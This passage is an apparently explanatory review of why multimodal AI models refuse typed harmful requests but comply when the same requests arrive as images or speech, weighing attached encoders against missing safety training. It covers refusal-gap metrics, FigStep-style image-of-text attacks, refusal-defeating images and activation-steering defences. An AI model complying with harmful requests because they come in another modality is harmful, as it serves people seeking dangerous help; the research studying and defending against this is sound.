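# Natively multimodal pretraining and attached encoders as causes of safety gaps between text, image and audio inputs

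## The refusal gap and the two ways of building a multimodal model

A multimodal model is an AI model that works with more than one kind of input or output (called a modality), such as text, images or sound. Most widely used chat assistants now accept images as well as text, and many accept speech. Their developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but the assistants sometimes comply with a request they would refuse as text when it comes in another form.

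A user can ask a multimodal model for instructions for making a nerve agent by typing the request, sending a picture of the typed sentence, or sending a recording of someone speaking it. The meaning is the same each time, so a model that refuses the typed request should also refuse the picture and the recording. Some models refuse the typed request but comply when it arrives as an image or as speech.

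The refusal gap puts a number on this. A researcher takes a set of harmful requests, prepares every request in both forms, and counts how many the model carries out in each. The share it carries out is the harmful compliance rate. (Many papers call it the attack success rate, even where the researchers did nothing more adversarial than ask.) For images,

refusal gap = harmful compliance rate for the image versions − harmful compliance rate for the typed versions

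and the gap for audio has the same form, with the spoken versions in the first term.

A model's rate of harmful compliance and its gap between modalities are separate quantities. A model that complies with 2 of 100 harmful requests when they are typed and 30 when they are shown as images would have a gap of 28 percentage points. A model that complies with 60 when they are typed and 62 when they are shown as images would have a gap of only 2 points, but it would be far less safe in both modalities. Much of the dispute about causes comes from citing the rate as evidence about the gap, or the gap as evidence about the rate.

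A model that already complies with 60% of typed requests cannot have a gap above 40 points, so a developer could shrink the gap by making the model refuse fewer typed requests. The gap also equals the share of requests that succeed only as images minus the share that succeed only as text, because requests that succeed in both forms cancel out. For the first model above, between 28 and 30 requests must succeed only as images. For the second, the totals are consistent with 2 requests succeeding only as images and none only as text, but also with 40 succeeding only as images and 38 only as text. Without results for each request, a gap of 2 points could mean that modality makes little difference or that it makes a large difference in both directions.

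### Pretraining and safety training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding layer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and further layers transform these vectors to predict the next token. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of material and adjust its parameters to improve its predictions. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta's announcement of the Llama 4 models, reports a training mixture of more than 30 trillion tokens. Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge, including knowledge that could help someone do harm, but doesn't teach it to refuse harmful requests consistently.

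The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes filtering the pretraining data, partly to lower the risk of unsafe output. Refusals, however, come mostly from post-training. For Llama 4, Meta started with light supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Next came reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. A final light round used pairs of better and worse answers. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches refusal, by pairing harmful requests with the responses the developer wants.

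Both developers mention safety work at this stage. Meta refers to "the right level of safety data at each stage", and the Gemma Team lists the policies its training enforces, which cover dangerous instructions, child sexual abuse material, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. Neither reports what share of the safety examples contained images or audio. This omission matters because two models with identical architectures could have quite different gaps if one was trained to refuse only typed requests and the other was trained on all modalities.

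### An encoder attached to a finished language model

Most multimodal models connect a separately pretrained vision encoder to a pretrained language model (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026, *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*). An encoder is a network that turns raw pixels or sound into vectors. Models built this way are called attached-encoder models or, in some papers, adapter-based models. The usual example is LLaVA-1.5 (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*). It is old for the field, but researchers still include it in comparisons, and its parts are easy to follow.

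The encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. It cuts a 336-by-336-pixel picture into patches 14 pixels wide, 24 to a side and 576 in all. CLIP's 24 layers turn the patches into vectors that encode what is in the picture. A language model cannot use these vectors directly because its layers take vectors that represent words.

The connector converts image vectors into vectors with the same dimensions as the language model's word embeddings. In the first LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) had described a few months earlier in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the connector was a single trained matrix *W* that multiplied the image vectors *Z* to give *H* = *WZ*. LLaVA-1.5 replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network.

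The third part is the language model, or backbone. LLaVA-1.5 uses Vicuna, a chat model with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2, according to *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024). The converted image vectors enter Vicuna just after the embedding layer. The smaller version's 32 layers (the count comes from *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026)) then process the picture as extra word-like vectors next to the typed words.

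Liu and colleagues trained the model in two stages. In the first, they trained only the connector, on image–caption pairs, and kept the encoder and language model frozen (unchanged). They compare this to "training a compatible visual tokenizer for the frozen LLM". In the second, they trained the connector and the language model together on examples of people asking about pictures and getting good answers, and the encoder stayed frozen. For LLaVA-1.5, the first stage used 558,000 pairs and took about 6 hours on eight A100 processors, and the second used 665,000 examples and took about 20 hours on the same hardware.

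The second-stage examples were meant to make the model answer. They included conversations about images, detailed descriptions, reasoning questions, and standard academic tests of reading text in pictures and locating objects. Vicuna was already a complete chat model before it received any image vectors, so anything it had learned about refusing came from text. The recipe therefore combines an attached encoder with safety training that predates the images. If LLaVA-1.5 has a refusal gap, studying this model alone cannot show which of the two is responsible.

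### One network trained on everything from the start

Meta's Chameleon (2024) uses the other approach, natively multimodal pretraining. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* that a separate network, called a VQ-VAE, encodes each picture as 1,024 vectors. It then quantizes them, replacing each vector with the number of the nearest entry in a fixed list. The picture becomes a sequence of 1,024 discrete tokens, like the tokens used for text.

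Image and text tokens go into one sequence, which a single network processes from its first layer. Meta trained that network from scratch on a mix of text and images, rather than starting from a finished language model. The same parameters learned from both together, and safety training could only come afterward. Because the network's output vocabulary includes image tokens, the design allows it to generate images as well as understand them.

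Chameleon is thus a jointly pretrained model, one that learned from text and other modalities together from the start of pretraining. It is also an early-fusion model, meaning that all modalities pass through the same network layers from the first layer on. However, Brown and colleagues class it with the models that depend on a separately trained image tokenizer. Its tokenizer, a VQ-VAE, compresses images and does not match them to language as CLIP does, but it still had to be trained beforehand and connected to the model.

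### Four properties behind the word "native"

Developers tend to call the newer kind of model "natively multimodal". The strictest definition comes from Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, who reserve the term for models trained from scratch on all modalities at once, without a pretrained language model or a pretrained vision encoder. Few commercial developers keep to that. In their usage the word runs together at least four properties, and a model can have some of them without the others:

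- when the other modality enters training: during pretraining alongside text, or after a language model already exists;
- where in the network image or audio signals first interact with text;
- whether a separate encoder remains;
- whether the model produces images as well as taking them in. Researchers call a model that does both a unified model, and it may or may not be jointly pretrained.

The table places LLaVA-1.5, Chameleon and four recent open model families on these properties.

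| Model | When images enter training | Where image and text first interact | Separate image encoder? | Produces images? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | After the language model is complete | First language-model layer, after the encoder | Yes, frozen throughout | No |
| Chameleon | From the start of pretraining | First layer, as discrete tokens | No, but a separately trained tokenizer | Yes, by design |
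| Llama 4 | In pretraining, jointly with text | In the backbone, after the encoder | Yes | No |
| Gemma 4 (all sizes but 12B) | In pretraining | In the backbone, after the encoder | Yes, frozen in pretraining | No |
| Gemma 4 12B | In pretraining, from scratch | First layer, as projected raw patches | No | No |
| Qwen3-VL | After text pretraining | First layer, with more image features added in the first three | Yes, trainable after a short first stage | No |
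| Qwen3.5 | In pretraining, interleaved with text | In the backbone, after the encoder | Yes | No |

Meta describes Llama 4 as having "native multimodality" with early fusion, although the model uses a separately trained vision encoder. The encoder is based on MetaCLIP, Meta's version of CLIP, and Meta trained it alongside a frozen Llama model to adapt it to the language model. Meta says early fusion let it pretrain jointly on unlabeled text, images and video, and its *Llama 4* product page contrasts this approach with "separate, frozen multimodal weights". On Meta's description, images still pass through the encoder before they interact with text, so the two first interact at about the same place in Llama 4 as in LLaVA-1.5. The difference is that Llama 4's backbone learned from images during pretraining rather than only afterward. Meta does not specify whether it kept training the encoder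 during that stage.

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* calls the whole family "natively multimodal", although most of the models in it use frozen encoders, which Meta's product page presents as something to move away from. The two small models, E2B and E4B, have a vision encoder of 150 million parameters and an audio encoder of 305 million. The 26B-A4B and 31B models have a vision encoder of 550 million and take no audio. The Gemma Team kept these encoders frozen while it pretrained the backbone on a mixture that included images.

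The 12B model is the exception, because the Gemma Team trained it from scratch without any encoder. It cuts an image into patches of 48 by 48 pixels, and one matrix multiplication with 35 million parameters projects each patch into the space of the word embeddings, with an added signal for its position. For audio sampled 16,000 times a second, the model directly projects each 40-millisecond slice, which consists of 640 numbers. This is early fusion in the full sense, but unlike Chameleon, the model doesn't turn patches into discrete tokens. The model family therefore contains both designs, which is rare for a family from one developer, and the post-training approach and safety policies are described as the same for all sizes. The models still differ in size, input types and perhaps data.

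Alibaba's Qwen team has built one model of each kind in succession. Qwen3-VL, described in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), has the same three parts as LLaVA-1.5: a pretrained encoder (Google's SigLIP-2), a two-layer connector that the team calls a merger, and a Qwen3 language model. Unlike LLaVA-1.5, it also feeds image features from three levels of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model, in addition to those that enter at the model's input.

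Qwen3-VL's training began much as LLaVA's did, with everything frozen except the merger, but this first stage used 67 billion tokens. The team then unfroze the entire model, including the encoder, and trained it on about 2.1 trillion more tokens of mixed text and visual material. LLaVA-1.5 saw 1.2 million examples in total. Both are attached-encoder models, but the amount of joint training their parts received differs by several orders of magnitude. An explanation of the refusal gap that fits LLaVA-1.5 because its parts are poorly integrated may not apply to Qwen3-VL.

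Qwen3.5 followed in February 2026; Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, noted the release of the first two models on the 17th. Alibaba calls it natively multimodal, and Qwen's model card describes "early fusion training on multimodal tokens". It still has a vision encoder, which *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), a paper on retrieval models built from Qwen3.5, describes as converting images and video frames into visual tokens that join the text tokens in the shared backbone. The main difference from Qwen3-VL is that Qwen3.5's backbone was trained natively on interleaved text, image and video tokens, whereas Qwen3-VL started from a text model.

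Strictly, a model is "native" only with respect to a particular modality. To build Qwen3.5-Omni, which also handles audio, the Qwen team took the language model and vision encoder from Qwen3.5 and added its own audio encoder. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a first training stage in which the language model stays fixed while the team trains the adapters and then the encoders, and a second stage that uses roughly 4 trillion tokens across all modalities. The model's backbone was therefore jointly pretrained on images, while sound comes in through an attached encoder. Testing such a model with spoken requests provides little evidence about the effects of joint pretraining on images, just as testing it with images provides little evidence about the effects of attaching an audio encoder.

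*FusionAudit* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 18 open models into levels of "nativeness" according to the depth at which visual information enters the computation. LLaVA-1.5 is at the lowest level, while Qwen3-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 E4B share the highest level that any of the 18 reaches. This classification may suit the study of robustness, but it is less helpful for finding the cause of the refusal gap, because it groups a model with an encoder attached to a finished language model (Qwen3-VL) with one whose backbone learned from images during pretraining (Qwen3.5). The paper also warns that the level varies together with model family, scale and training data, so trends across levels are only correlations.

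The early layers of an encoder-free model seem to do for sound roughly what an audio encoder does in other models. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) examines these layers in Gemma 4 12B and in Inkling-Small, an encoder-free model from the company Thinking Machines Lab. In both, the vectors for spoken input most closely resemble a representation of speech sounds at layer 7 or 8 and of whole words at layer 9, after which both kinds of information fall off quickly. As vision encoders, the early layers did worse than two real ones on a clustering test. Audio and text can interact from the first layer in such a model, but a spoken word takes several layers to become recognizable as a word. Whether refusal depends on where the two inputs can first interact or on where spoken words become recognizable is an open question that the architecture alone can't answer.

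### Encoders trained from scratch

The four properties are useful to distinguish because they don't always occur together in practice. The clearest demonstration concerns the encoder. Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models, with 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters, on mixtures of captioned images, documents that interleave text and pictures, and plain text. Some were early-fusion models, which had no encoder and used a linear layer to turn image patches into vectors. Others, which they call late-fusion models, had a vision encoder in front of the main network. All the models, including their encoders, were trained from random parameters.

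A model can therefore keep a separate encoder and still be native by the strict definition. The two designs, early fusion and late fusion, performed about equally. Their prediction error fell with computing power at almost the same rate, with exponents of −0.0492 for early fusion and −0.0494 for late fusion. Early fusion had a slight advantage in small models, but it faded as the models grew.

Brown and colleagues took the separation further, pointing out that an ordinary pretrained encoder combines prior learning, parameters reserved for vision, and a position in front of the shared network. They varied these one at a time, training every component themselves on common data and giving each recipe the same total computing budget, encoder pretraining included. An encoder trained from scratch with the backbone did as well as a pretrained one. With a backbone of 1.7 billion parameters, training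 without an encoder lowered the average score on questions about images from 44.4% to 39.0%, and giving the backbone the encoder's share of parameters did not help. Vision-only modules inside the first eight layers of the backbone matched the encoder, so the reserved parameters did not have to sit in front.

That partly contradicts Shukor and colleagues, who found no penalty for leaving out the encoder. Brown and colleagues attribute the disagreement to two choices in the earlier study: the encoder's learning rate may have been too low, and averaging the error over text and images obscured the signal from vision. Their explanation is fairly persuasive, and their test measures answers to visual questions directly, whereas the earlier study relied on prediction error.

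Both studies measured how well models understand pictures. Neither measured refusals, and understanding alone doesn't show what a model will refuse to do. However, the encoder-free model's largest deficit, in reading text and charts (25.2% against 38.2%), does matter for safety tests. If a test presents harmful requests as pictures of words, a model that reads poorly will carry out fewer of them, and its refusal gap will look smaller for a reason unrelated to refusal.

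Commercial developers have not settled on one design. Brown and colleagues mention Kimi K3, a Chinese open model whose developers trained a vision encoder from scratch jointly with the backbone. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling without an encoder, then gave its successor, Inkling 2 Small, a vision encoder with 292 million parameters.

### The causal question

The claim that attached encoders cause the refusal gap is a claim about what would happen if a developer built the same model differently. Write *G* for the gap, and let it depend on the design, the training data *D* and the safety training *S*. The question is whether

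*G*(joint pretraining, *D*, *S*) − *G*(attached encoder, *D*, *S*)

differs from zero when *D* and *S* are the same in both terms. Put in words: holding data and safety training fixed, would changing the design change the gap?

LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 4 differ in too many ways for a comparison to show whether the design affects the refusal gap. Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5 share a developer, but their training data differs as well as their design. Gemma 4 allows a closer comparison because its 12B model has no encoder, while other models in the family do. A proper experiment would closely resemble the one by Brown and colleagues, who compared matched models with and without encoders, then repeated the comparison starting from a language model already trained on a trillion tokens of text alone. It would also need to give all the models the same safety training and then test them with the same harmful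 requests in different modalities.

Even then, each comparison would need to vary only one property of the design. A result about removing the encoder would not necessarily apply to when images are introduced in training. The effect of timing is also harder to isolate, because introducing images earlier changes the order of the data even if the total amount stays the same.

"Holding safety training fixed" also has more than one reading, which may be the real source of the disagreement. Suppose a laboratory teaches two matched models to refuse using only typed examples, and finds a gap of 28 points with the attached encoder and 5 points with joint pretraining. Design would then have a large effect. If the laboratory added the same image refusals to both models' training and both gaps fell to 3 points, design would have almost no effect under that training, and the first result would still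 be correct. Someone who blames the encoder and someone who blames missing safety data could both cite this experiment as proof. How much design matters in practice depends on which *S* the developers of these models use, and so far they have published very little about it.

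## The case that the attached encoder is the main cause

People who blame the attached encoder for the refusal gap think refusals fail at the connection between the encoder and the language model because the two networks were trained separately.

Their argument concerns activations, the vectors that each layer of a network produces for each token. Researchers can read and alter the activations of open models, so much of the argument is testable. It goes as follows:

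1. The backbone learned to refuse from typed requests, so its refusals depend on the activations that typed requests produce.
2. The connector puts images in a different region of the space of activations. The distance between the regions is the representation gap.
3. A harmful request that involves an image therefore produces activations that do not set off the refusal.
4. If a developer trained the model on text and images together from the start, the distance would not arise, and refusals learned from text would cover images too.

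The causal claim depends on the last step. If jointly pretrained models also represent images and text far apart, that distance might explain failed refusals without the attached encoder being the cause. The same reasoning applies to audio encoders, but the evidence here comes from images and video.

We can safely say that LLaVA-1.5 learned to refuse from text alone, but this is only an assumption for newer models, because their developers rarely describe their safety training examples.

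### Refusals that disappear when an image is added

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) named the problem "safety alignment degradation" and proposed most of this explanation in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*. They used 1,110 harmful typed requests from the VLSafe dataset, which pairs each request with a harmless picture that the model doesn't need in order to answer. They kept each request the same and varied the picture, and a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, judged whether each answer was unsafe.

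Adding a blank image to a typed request is a good test of the encoder explanation, because it changes the activations without changing what the user is asking for. It doesn't quite measure the refusal gap, because the request is always typed. The table gives the percentage of requests each model carried out.

| Model | Typed request only | With original image | With blank image | Original image, one shared correction | Original image, separate correction per request |
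|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.9 | 61.5 | 56.9 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.7 | 31.8 | 38.5 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| ShareGPT4V | 4.1 | 57.1 | 52.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The first three columns of figures come from the same trained weights. After its training on images, LLaVA-1.5-7B still refused nearly all the typed requests, but it complied with more than half of them when a blank picture was added.

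To find out why, the researchers examined the top layer's activation for the last input token, which should reflect the whole input just before the model starts to answer. They reduced these activations to two dimensions and found that inputs with an image clustered apart from inputs without one, even when the image was blank.

Their method, CMRM, tries to undo this displacement while the model runs. Let *h*(*x*, img) be the activation for request *x* with its image, *h*(*x*) the activation for the request alone, and *h*(*x*, img′) the activation for the request with a meaningless image. The corrected activation is

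*h*\* = *h*(*x*, img) + α[*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*, img′)]

The term in brackets is the step from having an image present to having none, and α sets how much of that step to apply. The correction should preserve what the model learned from the particular picture, because the meaningless image did not contain that information. The last two columns of the table give the results, first with one direction estimated from many examples and then with each request's own difference. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the correction removed nearly all of the added compliance and lowered accuracy on a test of illustrated science questions by about 2 points.

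This is some of the best evidence for the encoder explanation because it comes from an intervention rather than a correlation. However, the correction seems to do more than restore lost refusals. ShareGPT4V, which has LLaVA's architecture but different training data, complied with 4.1% of the requests when they were typed without an image, and with only 1.5% when an image was included and the correction was applied. On a second dataset of typed prompts written to get around refusals, the figures were 10.2% and 1.1%. If the correction only returned activations to where text puts them, compliance should return to the text-only rate, not fall below it. The correction probably also pushes the model toward refusing in general.

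The results in *VLM-GUARD* (2025) have the same ambiguity. On 100 harmful instructions, adding a blank image raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's compliance from 15% to 34%. The researchers found the direction in which the model's activations differed between typed harmful and harmless questions, then strengthened it in requests that seemed harmful. Compliance fell to 6% with the blank image and to 4% without any image. The gap shrank from 19 points to 2 because the model became more cautious in both conditions.

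*VLM-GUARD* attributes the lost refusals to images making the activations for harmful and harmless requests less distinct than they are with text alone. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*. They studied three attached-encoder models, using harmful requests whose typed words were plainly harmful, and sorted the activations into harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused and harmful requests that it answered. Linear classifiers could separate the three groups almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings about safety or the law. This evidence suggests that the models recognized the harm but did not refuse.

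Wei and colleagues also argue that only part of the displacement matters. They drew a direction *d* from the average activation of refused requests to that of answered ones, and measured how far an image moved a request along it:

*s*(*x*) = [*h*(*x*, img) − *h*(*x*)] · *d*

Answered requests had moved further along *d* than refused ones, and removing only this component made the models safer. This is partly circular, because the researchers defined *d* by what the models had answered. But they computed it from one dataset and found the same pattern on others, which makes the result more convincing. If they are right, the total distance between images and text is a poor guide to safety, since most of it may be unrelated to refusal.

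### Reducing the distance during training

If the representation gap causes failed refusals, models with a larger gap should be less safe, and training that reduces the gap should make them safer. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) tested both predictions in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*.

They measured the distance between the distributions of image and text tokens in every layer and combined the results into one score on a logarithmic scale. Across models, this score correlated with harmful compliance at 0.71. When they measured the distance earlier, after the stage that trains the connector (which they call pretraining), the correlation was 0.78.

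These correlations are weak evidence because the paper lists distances for only five existing checkpoints, all LLaVA models or a close relative. Two pairs share a connector, so the earlier measurement takes only three distinct values. With five data points, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

The training experiment is more informative. The researchers' method, ReGap, adds a penalty to the ordinary captioning loss while the connector is being trained:

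*L* = *L*(caption) + α · (1/*mn*) Σₐ Σ_b ‖*v*ₐ − *t*_b‖²

Here *v*ₐ is one of *m* image tokens and *t*_b is one of *n* text tokens from the same image–caption pair. The double sum is the average squared (L2) distance between them, and α keeps the penalty about as large as the captioning loss. The penalty pulls the connector's output toward the region that words occupy. It uses no safety data, so the experiment changes how images enter the model but not its safety training. Of these studies, it comes closest to testing what happens to the gap when only the design changes.

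ReGap modestly reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's harmful compliance, from an average of 50.4% to 44.8% across seven test sets. The model's text-only backbone, Vicuna, complied 12.4% of the time, so ReGap removed about 15% of the difference between the two. On harmful typed requests accompanied by related photographs, LLaVA's rate fell from 68.3% to 52.0%. On FigStep, a benchmark that shows the harmful request as a picture of text, it barely changed, from 59.0% to 58.8%. ReGap helped other models more. The average fell from 39.5% to 30.6% for ShareGPT4V and from 54.4% to 30.1% for MiniGPT-4, although the researchers could test MiniGPT-4 on only three of the sets.

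The representation gap shrank much more than the compliance rate did. After fine-tuning, the ReGap checkpoint had a distance score of 1.85, compared with 3.81 for the ordinary version and 2.53 for ShareGPT4V. Yet LLaVA with ReGap complied with more harmful requests than the unmodified ShareGPT4V (44.8% against 39.5%). Someone who blames the encoder could reply, following Wei and colleagues, that the penalty reduces total distance but may leave the harmful component mostly intact. That reply is reasonable, but anyone who makes it has to give up the simple prediction that models with closer representations are safer.

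Yang and colleagues also retested CMRM, with a different judge and a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B fine-tuned with a less compute-intensive method. CMRM lowered average compliance only from 50.4% to 45.2%, far less than in the original study, and raised compliance on FigStep from 59.0% to 62.8%. The location of the harmful content may partly explain these results. In VLSafe the typed words are harmful and the picture is irrelevant, so canceling the picture's effect leaves a request that the model can already refuse. In FigStep the typed words are harmless, and canceling the general effect of having an image does not help the model refuse the harmful request written in the image.

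### Comparing the image shift with a random shift

Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether CMRM works only because any large disturbance to the activations makes a model refuse, and ruled this out for most of their models. They intervened at three layers in each of five models (LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2-VL-2B and Pixtral-12B), which gave fifteen combinations of model and layer.

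For each combination they calculated the average shift that a harmless image causes. They then gave the model harmful prompts with images designed to defeat its refusals, and subtracted the average shift at that one layer. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length. At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, on 63 prompts, the refusal rates were:

| Condition | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| No image | 1.00 |
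| With image | 0.16 |
| With image, average image shift subtracted | 0.62 |
| With image, random shift of equal size subtracted | 0.16 |

The average shift restored statistically significantly more refusals than the random one in 13 of the 15 combinations (11 after correcting for multiple comparisons). Its direction was nearly the same for harmless images as for images designed to defeat refusals. The researchers conclude that the direction mostly marks the presence of an image, whatever its content. This fits the claim that the connector puts images in a region of their own.

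The rate of 1.00 is guaranteed because the researchers tested only prompts that the model had refused as text. This excludes any requests that would succeed only as text, so the fall from 1.00 to 0.16 overstates the gap. The recovery to 0.62 is also unstable, since two other runs on the same model and layer reached only 0.35 and 0.33. Yin and colleagues attribute the 0.35 to an evaluation set that included the prompts used for calibration. This explanation is strange because the correction should work at least as well on the prompts used to estimate it.

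A larger problem is how they counted refusals. The main results rely on a list of typical refusal phrases, which gave refusal rates with images of 0.11 to 0.32 across the fifteen combinations. When a language model judged the answers instead, it also counted soft refusals and deflections that the list missed. The refusal rates rose to between 0.81 and 0.95, and the average recovery shrank from 0.41 to 0.08.

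The average shift still beat the random one in 13 of 15 combinations under the judge, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure, but its size is uncertain. If the judge was right, images mostly changed how these models declined and only occasionally changed whether they declined. Liu, Shang and colleagues used the same judge model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found 61.5% compliance in LLaVA-1.5-7B, so it does not simply miss harmful answers. The two studies used different prompts and different instructions for the judge, and it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

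The audit also gives evidence that the models lose refusals in different ways. A typed instruction to ignore the image had no effect on refusal in LLaVA-1.5-7B. In Qwen2.5-VL, the same instruction raised the refusal rate from 0.32 to 0.71 with the encoder and image still in place. This was a larger increase than subtracting the image shift produced in that run.

### Refusal directions from text work on images

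Two studies from 2026 suggest that Liu, Shang and colleagues' conclusion that safety learned from text does "not successfully transfer" to the region that images occupy is wrong, or at least badly worded.

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, computed a refusal direction from text alone. They averaged a model's activations on harmful typed requests that it refused, and subtracted the average for harmless ones that it accepted. They then strengthened this direction while the model processed images. In most layers, this increased refusals of unsafe images more than refusals of safe ones.

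The raw direction also caused many refusals of harmless images, because any image moved the activations along it. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the average activation for images of random colors, which have no meaning. With this adjustment, their method, MARS, raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate on unsafe images from 14% to 79%, while refusals of safe images rose only to 2%. In Molmo2, another open model, the adjustment reduced refusals of safe images from 99% to 7%.

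MARS also raised refusal rates on unsafe videos with harmless typed prompts, from 29% to 88% in Qwen3-VL but only from 5% to 12% in InternVL 3.5. In one model, Qwen3.5, MARS lowered accuracy on MMMU, a general test of questions with images, from 51% to 38%.

In *MMAligner*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from four other models. They used typed requests to locate a boundary in a model's activations beyond which the model usually refuses. When they pushed the activations of inputs with images across the same boundary, the models refused even harmless requests. Without that push, the activations of most unsafe inputs with images did not cross the boundary. Training the models to move those activations across it raised the average refusal rate to 99%.

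So the argument's third step needs rewording. Refusal learned from text does work on images once their activations reach the right place, but the activations of harmful images often don't reach it. The encoder explanation is still possible, and it is now more precise because it has to account only for why images end up in the wrong place. But the change also weakens the case for a new design. Zhang and colleagues closed most of the gap by further training with the encoder still attached, which is also what we would expect if missing safety training were the cause.

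Even the reworded version doesn't fit every model. In Gemma 3, D'Incà and colleagues found that both safe and unsafe images moved activations toward refusal, yet the unmodified model refused only 18% of the unsafe ones. If images caused failures simply by moving activations away from refusal, Gemma 3 should have refused too often.

The same researchers compared two kinds of request on HADES, a benchmark of harmful images. In one, the typed text was also harmful. In the other, they replaced it with a neutral request to explain the activity in the image, so only the image was harmful. The table gives refusal rates in percent.

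| Model | Harm in the typed words and the image | Harm only in the image | Harm only in the image, with MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2 | 89.4 | 17.2 | 92.0 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 88.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 85.7 | 17.9 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 94.7 | 62.0 | 98.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.5 | 65.3 | 99.5 |

All five of these newer models refused most requests when the typed words were harmful, even with an image attached. By contrast, a blank picture could stop LLaVA-1.5 from refusing such requests. The newer models often fail to refuse when only the image conveys the harm. An attached encoder could still be responsible if harmful content that comes through it activates the model's internal representation of harm too weakly, but CMRM was designed to correct a different mechanism.

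### Whether joint pretraining removes the distance

The experiments with CMRM, VLM-GUARD, ReGap and the audit all used models with an encoder attached to a pretrained language model. They are good evidence that a shift in activations matters in such models, but they cannot show that joint pretraining would remove the shift, because none included a jointly pretrained model.

The idea has some theoretical support. *Mind the Gap No More* (2026) analyzes models that process both DNA sequences and text. It defines the gap as the distance between the average activations of the two modalities, divided by the variation within each. It proves that attaching a separate DNA module gives a larger gap at the input than the native design, which uses one tokenizer for both, and that the native design keeps the gap small through every layer under standard continuity assumptions. The result may not carry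 over to images, because DNA is already written in letters that a text tokenizer can handle directly, while images share no such vocabulary with text.

The most direct measurements on images suggest the opposite. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) compared two jointly pretrained models, Chameleon and Emu3, with four that started from a pretrained language model. They gave the models 10,000 captioned pictures and measured the cosine similarity between image and text activations, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In Chameleon, the similarity stayed below 0.10 in every layer. In Emu3, it started at about 0.2 and fell to 0 by the last layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, a later attached-encoder model in the LLaVA family, it rose from 0.2 to 0.5.

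The jointly pretrained models, Chameleon and Emu3, therefore kept images and text further apart than the models with attached encoders did. Image generation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Both models generate images, which might require a separate region for image tokens, but two of the other four models also generate images, and their image and text activations still mixed in the late layers. The image tokenizer might explain the whole difference. Chameleon and Emu3 both use one that compresses pictures without matching them to language, and a jointly pretrained model without such a tokenizer might behave differently.

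Serra and colleagues measured understanding, not refusal. They compared image tokens with text tokens, as ReGap does. CMRM and the audit instead measure how far an image moves the activations from which the model begins its answer, and CMRM corrects that shift. A model could keep its image tokens far from its text tokens and still pass the relevant information to the point that determines whether it refuses. In Chameleon and Emu3, much of that information passes through a single token placed just after the image. Their finding undermines the claim that joint pretraining brings images and text together, but it doesn't show how well such models refuse.

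The distance between image and text activations also depends on the layer. *Through the LENS* (2026) reports that in some models the two begin apart and gradually mix toward the output, but in Qwen3-VL they mix early, partly separate and then mix again. The paper connects this pattern to the extra image features that Qwen3-VL feeds into its early layers. A single number for a model's representation gap doesn't capture such differences, and nobody has established which layer's distance matters most for refusal.

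The HADES results roughly test the prediction. Moving the harmful content from the text into the image alone lowered refusal by 33 points in Qwen3-VL, which has an attached encoder, and by 31 points in Qwen3.5, whose backbone learned from images during pretraining. If attaching the encoder were the main cause, Qwen3.5 should have had a clearly smaller drop. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two models differ in other ways besides design and Qwen3.5 still has an encoder.

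Stronger evidence against this position would come from comparing an attached-encoder model with a jointly pretrained one, using matched data and safety training. If both interpreted harmful images equally well and had refusal gaps of the same size, the attached encoder could not be the main cause.

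## The case that missing safety training is the main cause

People who blame missing safety training think a model refuses in the modalities in which its developers trained it to refuse, whatever its design. On this view, attached-encoder models look worse because research groups released so many of them without safety training on images. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, point out that open models usually follow LLaVA-1.5's two-stage training recipe, with hardly any examples of refusal in either stage, so the finished model has only the refusal behavior its language model already had.

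Safety training can be missing in two ways. The model may never have learned to refuse harmful images, or it may have learned to refuse and then lost some of that behavior in later training. In the first case, it will comply with harmful requests more often when they come as images than as text. In the second, if it is losing its refusals in general, it will comply more often with both, and the gap between them could shrink.

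### Refusals that fade during training on images

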